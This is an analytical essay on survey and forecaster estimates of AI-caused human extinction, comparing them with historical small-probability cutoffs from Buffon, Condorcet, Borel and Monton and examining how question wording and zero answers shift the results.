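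The mean barely changes when the seven omitted zeros are added back, whether as zeros or as a quadrillionth each. The geometric mean falls by more than two-thirds if each is entered as a quadrillionth, and becomes zero if they are entered as zeros. The data don't show which replacement value is right, so a geometric mean that includes replaced zeros partly reflects the analyst's guess about seven people.

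The median hardly changes either. Keeping the zeros moves the middle of the XPT ranking down by three or four places out of 156. The shift is the same whether those seven people meant 1 in a million or 1 in a quadrillion, because they count as seven low answers either way.

Leaving zeros out has a much larger effect when there are many of them. In the 2022 ESPAI, removing the 25% of respondents who typed 0 would raise the mean for the worst outcome from 14% to about 19%, and the median from 5% to at least 10%. The median would rise that much because people who answered at least 10% were 48% of all respondents but make up 64% of those with a non-zero answer. Replacing the zeros with any number below 5% would leave the original median unchanged, so the median with zeros included is the safest summary for this survey.

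Charts can also hide how zeros were treated. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the 1,321 ESPAI answers about extinction with those of 241 language models on a logarithmic scale. Such a scale has no position for 0, so a chart that uses it must omit the zeros or place them at some small value.

Grace and colleagues reported how they handled a similar problem in another part of the 2023 survey. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level AI their field had covered since they joined it. They planned to divide by the answers, so they changed the three answers of 0 to about one billionth. They also recorded "never" as 100 million years in answers to questions about dates, and checked that the exact number didn't affect the results.

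We can't reliably count how many people fall below a discounting cutoff, because an answer of 0 may be rounded. If every researcher who typed 0 in the 2022 ESPAI meant it literally, at least 25% of the sample was below every cutoff, including Buffon's 1 in 10,000. If they all meant "less than half a per cent", almost none of them may have been.

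## Does the wording of the question move answers across the cutoffs?

The wording of the question moves the public's answers across Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. In a survey attached to the XPT, college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 when the organisers asked for a percentage, which is 200 times the cutoff. When the organisers later showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 3,000 times lower than the cutoff. Experts and superforecasters might be much harder to move, but a far smaller change would also take their medians below the cutoff.

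### The "1 in X" experiment

The main public survey had 912 respondents, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their answers looked reasonable next to those of the XPT's participants. The public's 2% for AI extinction fell between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians, and its 5% for extinction from any cause fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

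Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described the follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspected that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The organisers therefore showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

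| Extinction by 2100 from | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Taken literally, the later answer makes AI extinction a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. In orders of magnitude, the public's median for AI moved as follows against four of the cutoffs:

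| Cutoff | Distance of 2% | Distance of 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | +2.3 | −3.5 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | +3.5 | −2.3 |
| Borel's human scale, 1 in a million | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | +13.6 | +7.8 |

Someone who relied on the public's estimate and used Buffon's, Condorcet's or Borel's cutoff would have to consider AI extinction based on the percentage survey but could ignore it based on the follow-up. Only Monton's cutoff is below both estimates, so someone using it would have to consider the risk either way.

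The wording had little effect on how AI compared with other dangers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage survey and 50% in the follow-up. The format would therefore matter less to a government that used such surveys only to rank risks than to one that compared the answers with a cutoff.

### Why the answers fell

One possible cause is the percentage format. People mostly see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" odds in settings such as lotteries. A person who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. Small numbers are also awkward to type as percentages. 1 in 30 million becomes 0.0000033%, while on the "1 in X" form a person can make an answer ten times smaller by adding a zero.

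The examples could also have lowered the answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A respondent who has just read about lightning deaths and future presidents might choose a number similar in size to those in the examples.

Because the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Separating them would take four groups:

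| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | not part of the experiment |
| "1 in X" | not part of the experiment | 1 in 30 million |

The examples of rare events could not explain the fall alone if people who saw them still answered about 2% when asked for a percentage, and neither could the "1 in X" format if people who saw no examples answered about 1 in 50 when asked to use it. The fall might require both changes, with the examples suggesting a tiny number and the format making it easy to write down.

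Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results proposed a similar test. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see fairly common events in "1 in X" form, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. One commenter expected the rare examples to matter more, while another thought the fall would mostly persist with hardly any examples.

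Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's answers. In a further survey, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number still on it. Those people seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", so the organisers' choice of examples largely determined whether their answers fell above or below a cutoff.

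There is also some evidence that the percentage format alone doesn't keep people from giving very small answers. On the percentage form, the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. At least half of the respondents therefore entered a number far below 1%, and below Buffon's cutoff, for the nearer date, but they didn't do so for 2100.

Respondents may also have taken the second survey as a hint. After seeing a list of rare events and the same question again, they may have concluded that the organisers thought their first number was too high.

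### Which answer is better?

Even a well-controlled experiment on why the two medians differ would not show which one better reflects what people believe, because examples can mislead people or teach them what a small probability means.

Karger demonstrated the second effect during the interview. He asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so her first answer was at least 20 times too low and her second was within a factor of 1.5.

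Here a rare example raised the estimate, so such examples don't always lower answers. But Rodriguez could compare two familiar causes of death, and anyone can check the result against mortality data. A person who learns how often lightning kills people learns almost nothing about AI, so the example can only help them understand what the number means.

How a person describes a risk in words can also differ from the number they give, even when the question format stays the same. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she put it at about 15%. That is five times the AI experts' median in the XPT and about 40 times the superforecasters'. Someone who heard only that she was an optimist would probably have guessed a much lower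 number.

### Answers that must add up to 100%

ESPAI's five-outcome question encourages rounding, which can raise small estimates as well as lower them. A researcher who thinks the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome is 1 in a million has to either round it or type 0.0001% and make the other four answers add up to 99.9999%.

Rounding a belief of 1 in a million down to 0% puts the answer below every cutoff, while rounding it up to 1% makes the answer 10,000 times the real belief and 100 times Buffon's cutoff. Whole-number answers therefore can't fall near Buffon's cutoff or any lower one. A survey of this kind can separate people who think the risk is 5% from people who think it is 20%, but it is close to useless for separating 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

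Having to divide 100% among five boxes might also raise answers, because a respondent with no clear opinion could start from 20% for each outcome and then adjust. But this probably doesn't explain the 5% median. The 2023 survey's separate question about extinction or disempowerment produced the same median without requiring answers to add up to 100%, although it described a somewhat different event. Both questions asked for percentages, so comparing them doesn't show how respondents would answer in a "1 in X" format.

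### Would experts and superforecasters move too?

People often cite a median of a few per cent among AI experts as a reason to take the danger seriously. A critic commenting on the institute's announcement asked whether the format of the question had produced the experts' high estimates too, and whether the same experts would have said something like 1 in 50,000 if the organisers had asked for odds.

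A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's main participants. Most of the experts had views on the subject before they joined, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the average graduate.

The critic accepted that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose that odds lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, compared with almost six for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. Both would be below Buffon's and Condorcet's numbers. The falls needed to reach those cutoffs are smaller still:

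| Group | Median for AI extinction by 2100 | Fall needed to reach Buffon's cutoff | Fall needed to reach Condorcet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 38-fold | 550-fold |
| Public | 2% | 200-fold | 2,900-fold |
| AI experts | 3% | 300-fold | 4,300-fold |

The superforecasters' estimate would reach Buffon's cutoff if the question format shifted it by a little over a quarter as many orders of magnitude as it shifted the public's. It would reach Condorcet's cutoff if the format shifted it by a little under half as many.

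The superforecasters' tiny percentages for natural extinction and for AI extinction by 2030 give the staff member's reply some support. However, the public also gave a tiny percentage for 2030, and its answer for 2100 still fell 600,000-fold, so giving a small number for one date doesn't guarantee that a person's number for another date is stable.

Anchoring could have affected the XPT's main participants through their background reading. The material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The experts' median of 3% is close to most of these figures, which fits the suspicion that they didn't want to stray far from the list. But experts who had formed their views by reading the same literature would also have ended up near it without any anchoring. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5%, so the list can't have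 anchored them strongly. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that the list had kept some people's answers down because they didn't want to look more extreme than well-known pessimists.

Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about the risk gave higher numbers. This is weak evidence that careful thought doesn't usually lead people towards 1 in 30 million. But those researchers all answered in percentages, so the finding, like the staff member's reply, doesn't measure the effect of the format.

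Repeating the experiment with experts and superforecasters would be the direct test. Karger told Rodriguez in September 2024 that the institute had not yet done so but might in the future.

Answers could depend on how the question describes the event as well as on the number format. The XPT's threshold for extinction was about 5,000 survivors, which would require about 99.99994% of humanity to die. One commenter suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of between 99% and 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 people alive, 160 times the threshold. The commenter suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss, and expected this to lower estimates of extinction.

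### Research on judging small chances

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris and the institute, 2023) describes a common pattern in which people ignore very unlikely events until somebody asks about them, and then give them too much weight. If that happened in the XPT, asking about AI extinction would itself have raised the answers, whatever the format of the question.

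*Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people tend to overestimate rare events when they state a probability but give them too little weight when they make repeated choices. In a field study, people thought the risk had gone down immediately after a suicide bombing, yet they behaved more cautiously. A stated probability may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone is ignoring a danger. The finding about choices may not apply to human extinction, because nobody makes repeated choices about it and learns from the results.

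How easily people can picture an event also affects how likely they think it is. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. They took the claim of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Similarly, a survey that describes in detail how AI might kill everyone could produce higher estimates than one that only names the outcome. Some low estimates may also come from people who can't imagine how it would happen, and their inability to imagine it is weak evidence that it won't.

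Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identified slow feedback about accuracy as a basic problem for forecasts of existential risk. According to Morris, the institute plans to avoid this problem by testing top forecasters on small probabilities in other areas. One test would check whether their answers contradict one another, and another would use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities.

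Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the lower estimate of a catastrophe as if it were the higher one. Condorcet's cutoff lies between those two numbers, so under this rule a risk small enough to ignore would be treated as too large to ignore. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people rarely think about chances as low as 0.000001% and so use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If he is right, published estimates near the cutoffs are more often too high than too low.

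Pinsent also suggested asking people to choose an order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. That would avoid the awkward decimals, but the list would still need a lowest range, and Karger's respondents who picked the lowest number available might pick that.

By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on which methods produce the most accurate answers for low and middling probabilities. Karger said some methods were doing better than others, but the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people and the result might not last. Such research can identify the best way to ask about risks such as lightning or falling fridges, but researchers would then have to assume that the same method works for extinction.

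Until then, Karger suggests that people who use these forecasts in models should add uncertainty to account for the question's format. How they add it can move the estimate across Buffon's cutoff. The ordinary mean of the public's two medians is about 1%, well above that cutoff, while their geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff and above Condorcet's.

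## How many orders of magnitude separate the estimates from the cutoffs?

The XPT superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude above Buffon's cutoff, 2.7 above Condorcet's and 12.9 above Monton's. The 2023 sceptics' median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe is also above all three. Thorstad's 1 in 5 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs but 8.6 orders above Monton's. But the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is two orders below Buffon's cutoff, and their 0.38% for 2100 also falls below it when converted into a yearly risk.

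### The distance table

The number of orders of magnitude between an estimate and a cutoff is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. The estimate of 0.38% is 0.0038 and Buffon's cutoff is 0.0001, so the estimate is 38 times the cutoff, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude above it.

Condorcet's cutoff of 1 in 144,768 gives a ratio of 0.0038 × 144,768 ≈ 550, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, which Kosonen also writes as 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, gives a ratio of 7.6 trillion, or 12.9 orders of magnitude.

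| Who gave the estimate | Event and date | Estimate | Buffon | Condorcet | Borel, human scale | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts | extinction, 2100 | 3% | +2.5 | +3.6 | +4.5 | +13.8 |
| Public, asked for a percentage | extinction, 2100 | 2% | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.3 | +13.6 |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | catastrophe, 2100 | 2% | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.3 | +13.6 |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | catastrophe, 2050 | 1% | +2.0 | +3.2 | +4.0 | +13.3 |
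| XPT superforecasters | extinction, 2100 | 0.38% | +1.6 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +12.9 |
| 2023 sceptics | existential catastrophe, 2100 | 0.12% | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +12.4 |
| XPT superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | extinction, 2100 | 0.088% | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +12.2 |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | catastrophe, 2030 | 0.08% | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +12.2 |
| Fodor | extinction, 2120 | 1 in 200,000 | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +10.0 |
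| Thorstad | existential catastrophe, 2070 | 1 in 5 million | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | +8.6 |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" | extinction, 2100 | 1 in 30 million | −3.5 | −2.3 | −1.5 | +7.8 |
| Lowest non-zero XPT answer | extinction, 2100 | 1 in 100 billion | −7.0 | −5.8 | −5.0 | +4.3 |

Fodor's figure comes from a list of earlier forecasts that Hadshar presented alongside the XPT's extinction results. Hadshar warned that definitions and dates vary.

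The public's "1 in X" answer is the only group median in this table below Buffon's cutoff. The other negative distances are for individuals' estimates. Every estimate is above Monton's cutoff, and even one person's answer of 1 in 100 billion is 20,000 times that cutoff.

Some of the positive distances from Buffon's cutoff are small. The 0.088% from the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores is about nine times the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval around the full group's 0.38% runs from 0.10% to 0.75%, or distances of +1.0 to +1.9.

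The choice of cutoff affects the result more than the choice of forecaster. Buffon's and Monton's cutoffs are 11.3 orders of magnitude apart, and the highest and lowest estimates in the table are 9.5 apart. Excluding the "1 in X" answer, the group medians span only 1.6 orders of magnitude.

Most of these estimates would be negligible under some of the older, higher cutoffs. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 0.3 orders of magnitude below d'Alembert's 1 in 128 and 0.9 below the 1 in 32 in Nicolaus Bernoulli's worked example. Even the AI experts' 3% is slightly below 1 in 32 (3.125%). Both cutoffs came from judgements about a coin game, and few people would apply them to their own deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38% is still 12.6 orders of magnitude above Borel's terrestrial limit and 47.6 above his cosmic one.

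LeCun's "under 0.01%" has no row because it is an upper limit. It is below Buffon's cutoff, but it could be up to 1.2 orders of magnitude above Condorcet's or any distance below it. The seven XPT participants who answered exactly 0 have no row either, because zero is infinitely many orders of magnitude below any cutoff.

Once an estimate is below a cutoff, the size of the gap makes no difference to the decision. A planner using Buffon's cutoff would ignore both Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million and the lowest XPT answer of 1 in 100 billion. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers this a defect, because people who discount small probabilities become indifferent between taking a small risk and taking a much smaller one. But the larger the gap, the more new evidence a person would need before the risk counted. To reach Buffon's cutoff, Thorstad's estimate would have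 to rise 500-fold and the lowest XPT answer 10 million-fold.

Fodor's estimate of 1 in 200,000 is just below Condorcet's cutoff of 1 in 144,768, and it is hard to believe that one of these probabilities deserves attention while the other deserves none. *In Defense of Timidity* argues that "tiny probability" is a vague idea, like "small city", and proposes a range instead of a single cutoff. In its example, the cutoff is normally 1 in a trillion but can vary from 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion depending on the case. A planner would always count probabilities above that range and always ignore those below it. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is 1.5 orders of magnitude above the top of the range, so it would always count. The lowest XPT answer is inside the range but above the normal cutoff, so it would normally count but could be ignored in some cases.

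That range extends three orders of magnitude on either side of its central figure. A range of the same width around Condorcet's number would run from about 1 in 145 to 1 in 145 million. It would contain the superforecasters' 0.38%, the sceptics' 0.12%, Thorstad's estimate and the public's "1 in X" answer, so we couldn't tell from the range alone whether any of them is small enough to ignore.

### Dates and events

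The table below gives the distance from Buffon's cutoff for the XPT superforecasters' medians. To get the distance from Condorcet's, add 1.2.

| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 0.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.0 | +1.9 | +2.3 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | +1.9 | +2.6 | +3.0 |

The superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 is a hundredth of Buffon's cutoff and about a seventh of Condorcet's. Their median for 2050 is three times Buffon's cutoff and 43 times Condorcet's. Between those dates, the probability reaches Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 in about 2037 if it grows by the same amount each year, or in about 2047 if it grows by the same percentage.

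This is consistent, because the probability that an event happens by a given date can't fall as the date moves further away. The superforecasters' medians make AI extinction negligible by Buffon's standard over the 8 years from the 2022 tournament to 2030, but not over the 78 years to 2100. The 2030 figure alone therefore shows very little about the rest of the century, and the superforecasters put more than nine-tenths of their total risk after 2050.

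The choice between catastrophe and extinction makes the most difference for the nearest date. According to the superforecasters' medians, AI catastrophe is 100 times as likely as AI extinction by 2030, but 5.6 times as likely by 2100. Their median of 0.01% for AI catastrophe by 2030 equals Buffon's cutoff, so whether to ignore it depends on whether the rule covers probabilities equal to the cutoff. Buffon treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 as zero. Under Kosonen's main definition, one ignores only probabilities below the cutoff, although she notes that the definition could also include those equal to it.

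Among the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2050 is 0.7 orders of magnitude below Buffon's cutoff, while the median for AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1.7 orders above it.

Two rows of the main table cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Anyone who assigns a probability of 1 in 5 million to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI must assign the same probability or less to extinction from that source. Thorstad's estimate for extinction would therefore be at least as far below the cutoffs. The 2023 sceptics' +1.1 is likewise an upper limit on their distance for extinction.

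An underground refuge or a large food reserve could help after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an AI disaster, so its value depends on the combined risk. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2030 were 0.0001% from AI, 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0004% from natural causes other than disease. Each is below Buffon's cutoff of 0.01%, but the group's separate median for extinction from any cause was equal to it.

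Including other causes of catastrophe widens the gap less when AI already accounts for most of the risk. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median estimates were 10% for a catastrophe from AI and 15% for one from any cause, which are 3.0 and 3.2 orders of magnitude above Buffon's cutoff. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

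### Years, days and milliseconds

The following table converts a probability of 0.38% over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 into yearly, daily and hourly risks, assuming that the risk is constant.

| Length of period | Chance of AI extinction in one period | Buffon | Condorcet | Borel, human scale | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 years | 0.38% | +1.6 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +12.9 |
| 1 year | about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +11.0 |
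| 1 day | 1 in 7.5 million | −2.9 | −1.7 | −0.9 | +8.4 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 180 million | −4.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 | +7.0 |

The yearly risk is below Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's, and the daily risk is below both. The period over which the risk equals the cutoff is about two years for Buffon's, 52 days for Condorcet's, a week for Borel's human scale and a third of a millisecond for Monton's.

Buffon and Condorcet both took their numbers from the risk of dying within 24 hours, so a sceptic could argue that their cutoffs should be compared with the daily risk of AI extinction. On that view, Buffon's man of 56, who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, has even less reason to worry about a daily extinction risk 750 times smaller.

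But people who never worry about dying before tomorrow still write wills and save for their families, because those decisions concern decades rather than days. Buffon applied his cutoff to a lottery ticket as well as to daily risks, and a ticket's chance of winning has no natural time period.

The best period to use is the one the decision affects. Someone deciding whether to go outside this afternoon can reasonably consider this afternoon's risk. A law on AI development might remain in force for decades, so legislators would need the probability for those decades.

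The superforecasters expected the yearly risk to change over time, and the differences between their medians give a rough idea of how.

| Years | Rough risk of AI extinction per year | Buffon | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1 in 8 million | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2051–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

These figures are approximate, because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median forecast for the years between. They suggest that the average yearly risk is below Buffon's cutoff in all three periods, even though the total risk by 2100 is 38 times the cutoff. A government that applied Buffon's cutoff to one year at a time could therefore ignore the risk of extinction from AI every year until 2100.

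Safety regulators avoid some of this confusion by stating a period along with the cutoff. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes many such rules in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency requires no clean-up of an abandoned waste site if the site adds less than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a heavily exposed person. For people living near a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal amounts to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million of sudden death from an accident. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to withstand the "100-year flood", which is the level that floodwater has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year.

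In the next table, the 0.38% is converted to match the period of each rule, with 78 years standing for a lifetime.

| Rule | Cutoff | AI extinction over the same period | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sites | 1 in a million per lifetime | 0.38% | +3.6 |
| Nuclear reactors | 1 in 2 million per year | 0.005% | +2.0 |
| Levees | 1 in 100 per year | 0.005% | −2.3 |

The yearly risk of AI extinction is below Buffon's cutoff but about 100 times the cutoff for nuclear reactors, so converting to a yearly risk doesn't make the danger negligible by every standard. The cutoff for levees is much higher, presumably because protection against ever larger floods is expensive and a flooded town can recover. Yearly risks also add up over time. If each year is independent, a place with a 1% yearly chance of an extreme flood has a 54% chance of at least one such flood over 78 years.

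These rules offer only a rough comparison. The first two concern the extra risk to a single person, while extinction caused by AI would kill nearly everyone at once. Adler doubts that the cutoffs have a good moral basis. He argues that a fully rational official would have no use for them, though some may be defensible as shortcuts for officials with limited time and information.

### Splitting one outcome into many

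If the 0.38% risk is divided into about 28,500 daily risks, each is far below Buffon's cutoff, so naive discounting excludes the whole risk. Kosonen calls this weakness the Outcome Individuation Problem. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says it would be "mad" to ignore a high total risk because someone had divided it so finely, but she finds it hard to see how naive discounting can avoid this.

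Dividing an outcome by cause has the same effect. Suppose AI could cause extinction in 50 equally likely ways, such as through an engineered disease or an attack on food supplies. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% equally among them gives each a probability of 0.0076%, which is below Buffon's cutoff. A forecaster who divided the same risk among more causes would therefore have more reason to ignore it.

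The XPT contains a real case of this kind. In a separate survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.01% for extinction by 2100 from engineered diseases and 0.0018% from natural ones. Hadshar reports the sum as 0.012% for biological extinction. Buffon's rule lets a planner ignore both causes if they are considered separately, but not if their probabilities are added.

A rule that merges equally good or bad outcomes would combine the 50 ways for AI to cause extinction if each killed the same people at the same time and caused them the same suffering. It wouldn't combine extinction on 15 February with extinction on 16 February, because the later date gives billions of people another day of life. Kosonen points out that the rule could then make every possible extinction negligible, however high the total risk.

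She also considers lowering the cutoff until some outcomes exceed it, but this fails when every outcome has a probability of zero. Her example is a perfectly sharp dart that could hit any of infinitely many points on a board, each worth a different amount. The dart must land somewhere, but its chance of hitting any particular point is zero.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) go further in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, arguing that any such cutoff either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, including certain death, or is unusable for people with limited time and information. Someone could end up ignoring a certain death by splitting it into smaller risks. If a poison is sure to kill a man within a year and is equally likely to do so at any minute, the chance for each minute is 1 in 525,600, which is below Condorcet's cutoff. He could then ignore his own death entirely by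 considering each minute separately.

Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith, who support discounting, think a person facing repeated choices should evaluate similar ones together and stop discounting if their combined probability exceeds the cutoff. A government that renews its AI safety budget every year would then combine 78 yearly risks of about 1 in 20,500 into a single risk of 0.38%. It could no longer use Buffon's cutoff to ignore the danger one year at a time. It would still have to decide which choices are similar enough to combine, which the probabilities don't determine.

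### Adding probabilities together

Under tail discounting, the number to compare with the cutoff is the total probability of everything at least as bad as AI extinction.

Suppose a planner uses Buffon's cutoff of 0.01%, accepts the superforecasters' medians and thinks nothing could be worse than extinction. To keep the arithmetic simple, also suppose extinction is equally bad whatever its cause or date. Tail discounting then removes the worst 0.01 percentage points of probability, all of which come from extinction.

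| Period | Extinction from any cause | Removed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0% |
| By 2050 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 97% |
| By 2100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% | 99% |

The planner can ignore extinction by 2030, but must count nearly all of the risk by 2050 or 2100.

The answer for 2030 changes if some futures are worse than extinction. Kosonen suggests that a world full of human and animal suffering might be one. If the planner gives such futures a probability of 0.004%, tail discounting removes them first and then takes the remaining 0.006 percentage points from extinction, so 40% of the extinction risk still counts. If the worse futures had a probability of 0.01% or more, tail discounting would remove only those futures, and all of the extinction risk would count, including the part from AI, even though it is only 1 in a million.

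A positive distance in the main table is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If AI extinction alone has a probability of 0.38%, removing 0.01 percentage points leaves at least 0.37%, whatever else the planner believes about bad outcomes.

A negative distance can be misleading, because a risk below the cutoff may still count under tail discounting. Someone might give AI extinction a probability of 1 in 5 million but put extinction from all causes at 1 in 1,000. With Buffon's cutoff, tail discounting would remove a tenth of the total probability of extinction, so nine-tenths of the risk from AI would still count if all extinctions are equally bad. In a world of 8 billion people, that is about 1,440 expected deaths, enough to justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. Under naive discounting, the figure would be zero if the person treats AI extinction as a separate outcome.

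### The chance of averting the catastrophe

Some people apply the cutoff to the probability that a particular action averts the catastrophe. Kosonen makes the deliberately cautious assumptions that an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction has a 0.1% chance of happening in the next 100 years, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The spending would then have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is 1.0 order of magnitude below Buffon's cutoff, 0.2 above Condorcet's and 10.3 above Monton's. At the same rate, a donor who gives $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance, which is 6.0 orders below Buffon's cutoff and 4.8 below Condorcet's, but 5.3 above Monton's. *In Defense of Timidity* accepts that rich societies can spend enough to raise the probability above a reasonable cutoff, and defends discounting only for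 individuals.

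## Can an estimate below the cutoffs be well supported?

An estimate below 1 in a million can have strong support when people understand how the event comes about. A lottery operator can calculate the chance of a jackpot exactly, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by studying thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has comparable data or theory for AI extinction, so anyone who puts it below 1 in 10,000 relies on judgement. No forecaster's track record shows such precision, and a small doubt about the reasoning can raise the estimate back to Buffon's cutoff. Critics reply that the same doubt would make almost any imaginable disaster too likely to ignore.

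### The XPT questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

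Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
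| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. That would be the chance of all four results if they were independent, but they weren't, because the same rapid progress in AI led to all of them. A sceptic can make the same mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards an AI catastrophe, if each probability doesn't assume that the earlier steps have happened.

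Forecasters had made similar errors before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do on MATH by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but progress was much faster. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. In the XPT, however, the experts came closer than the forecasters, so neither group has been consistently better at predicting AI progress.

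Someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The XPT's participants also didn't underestimate every technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

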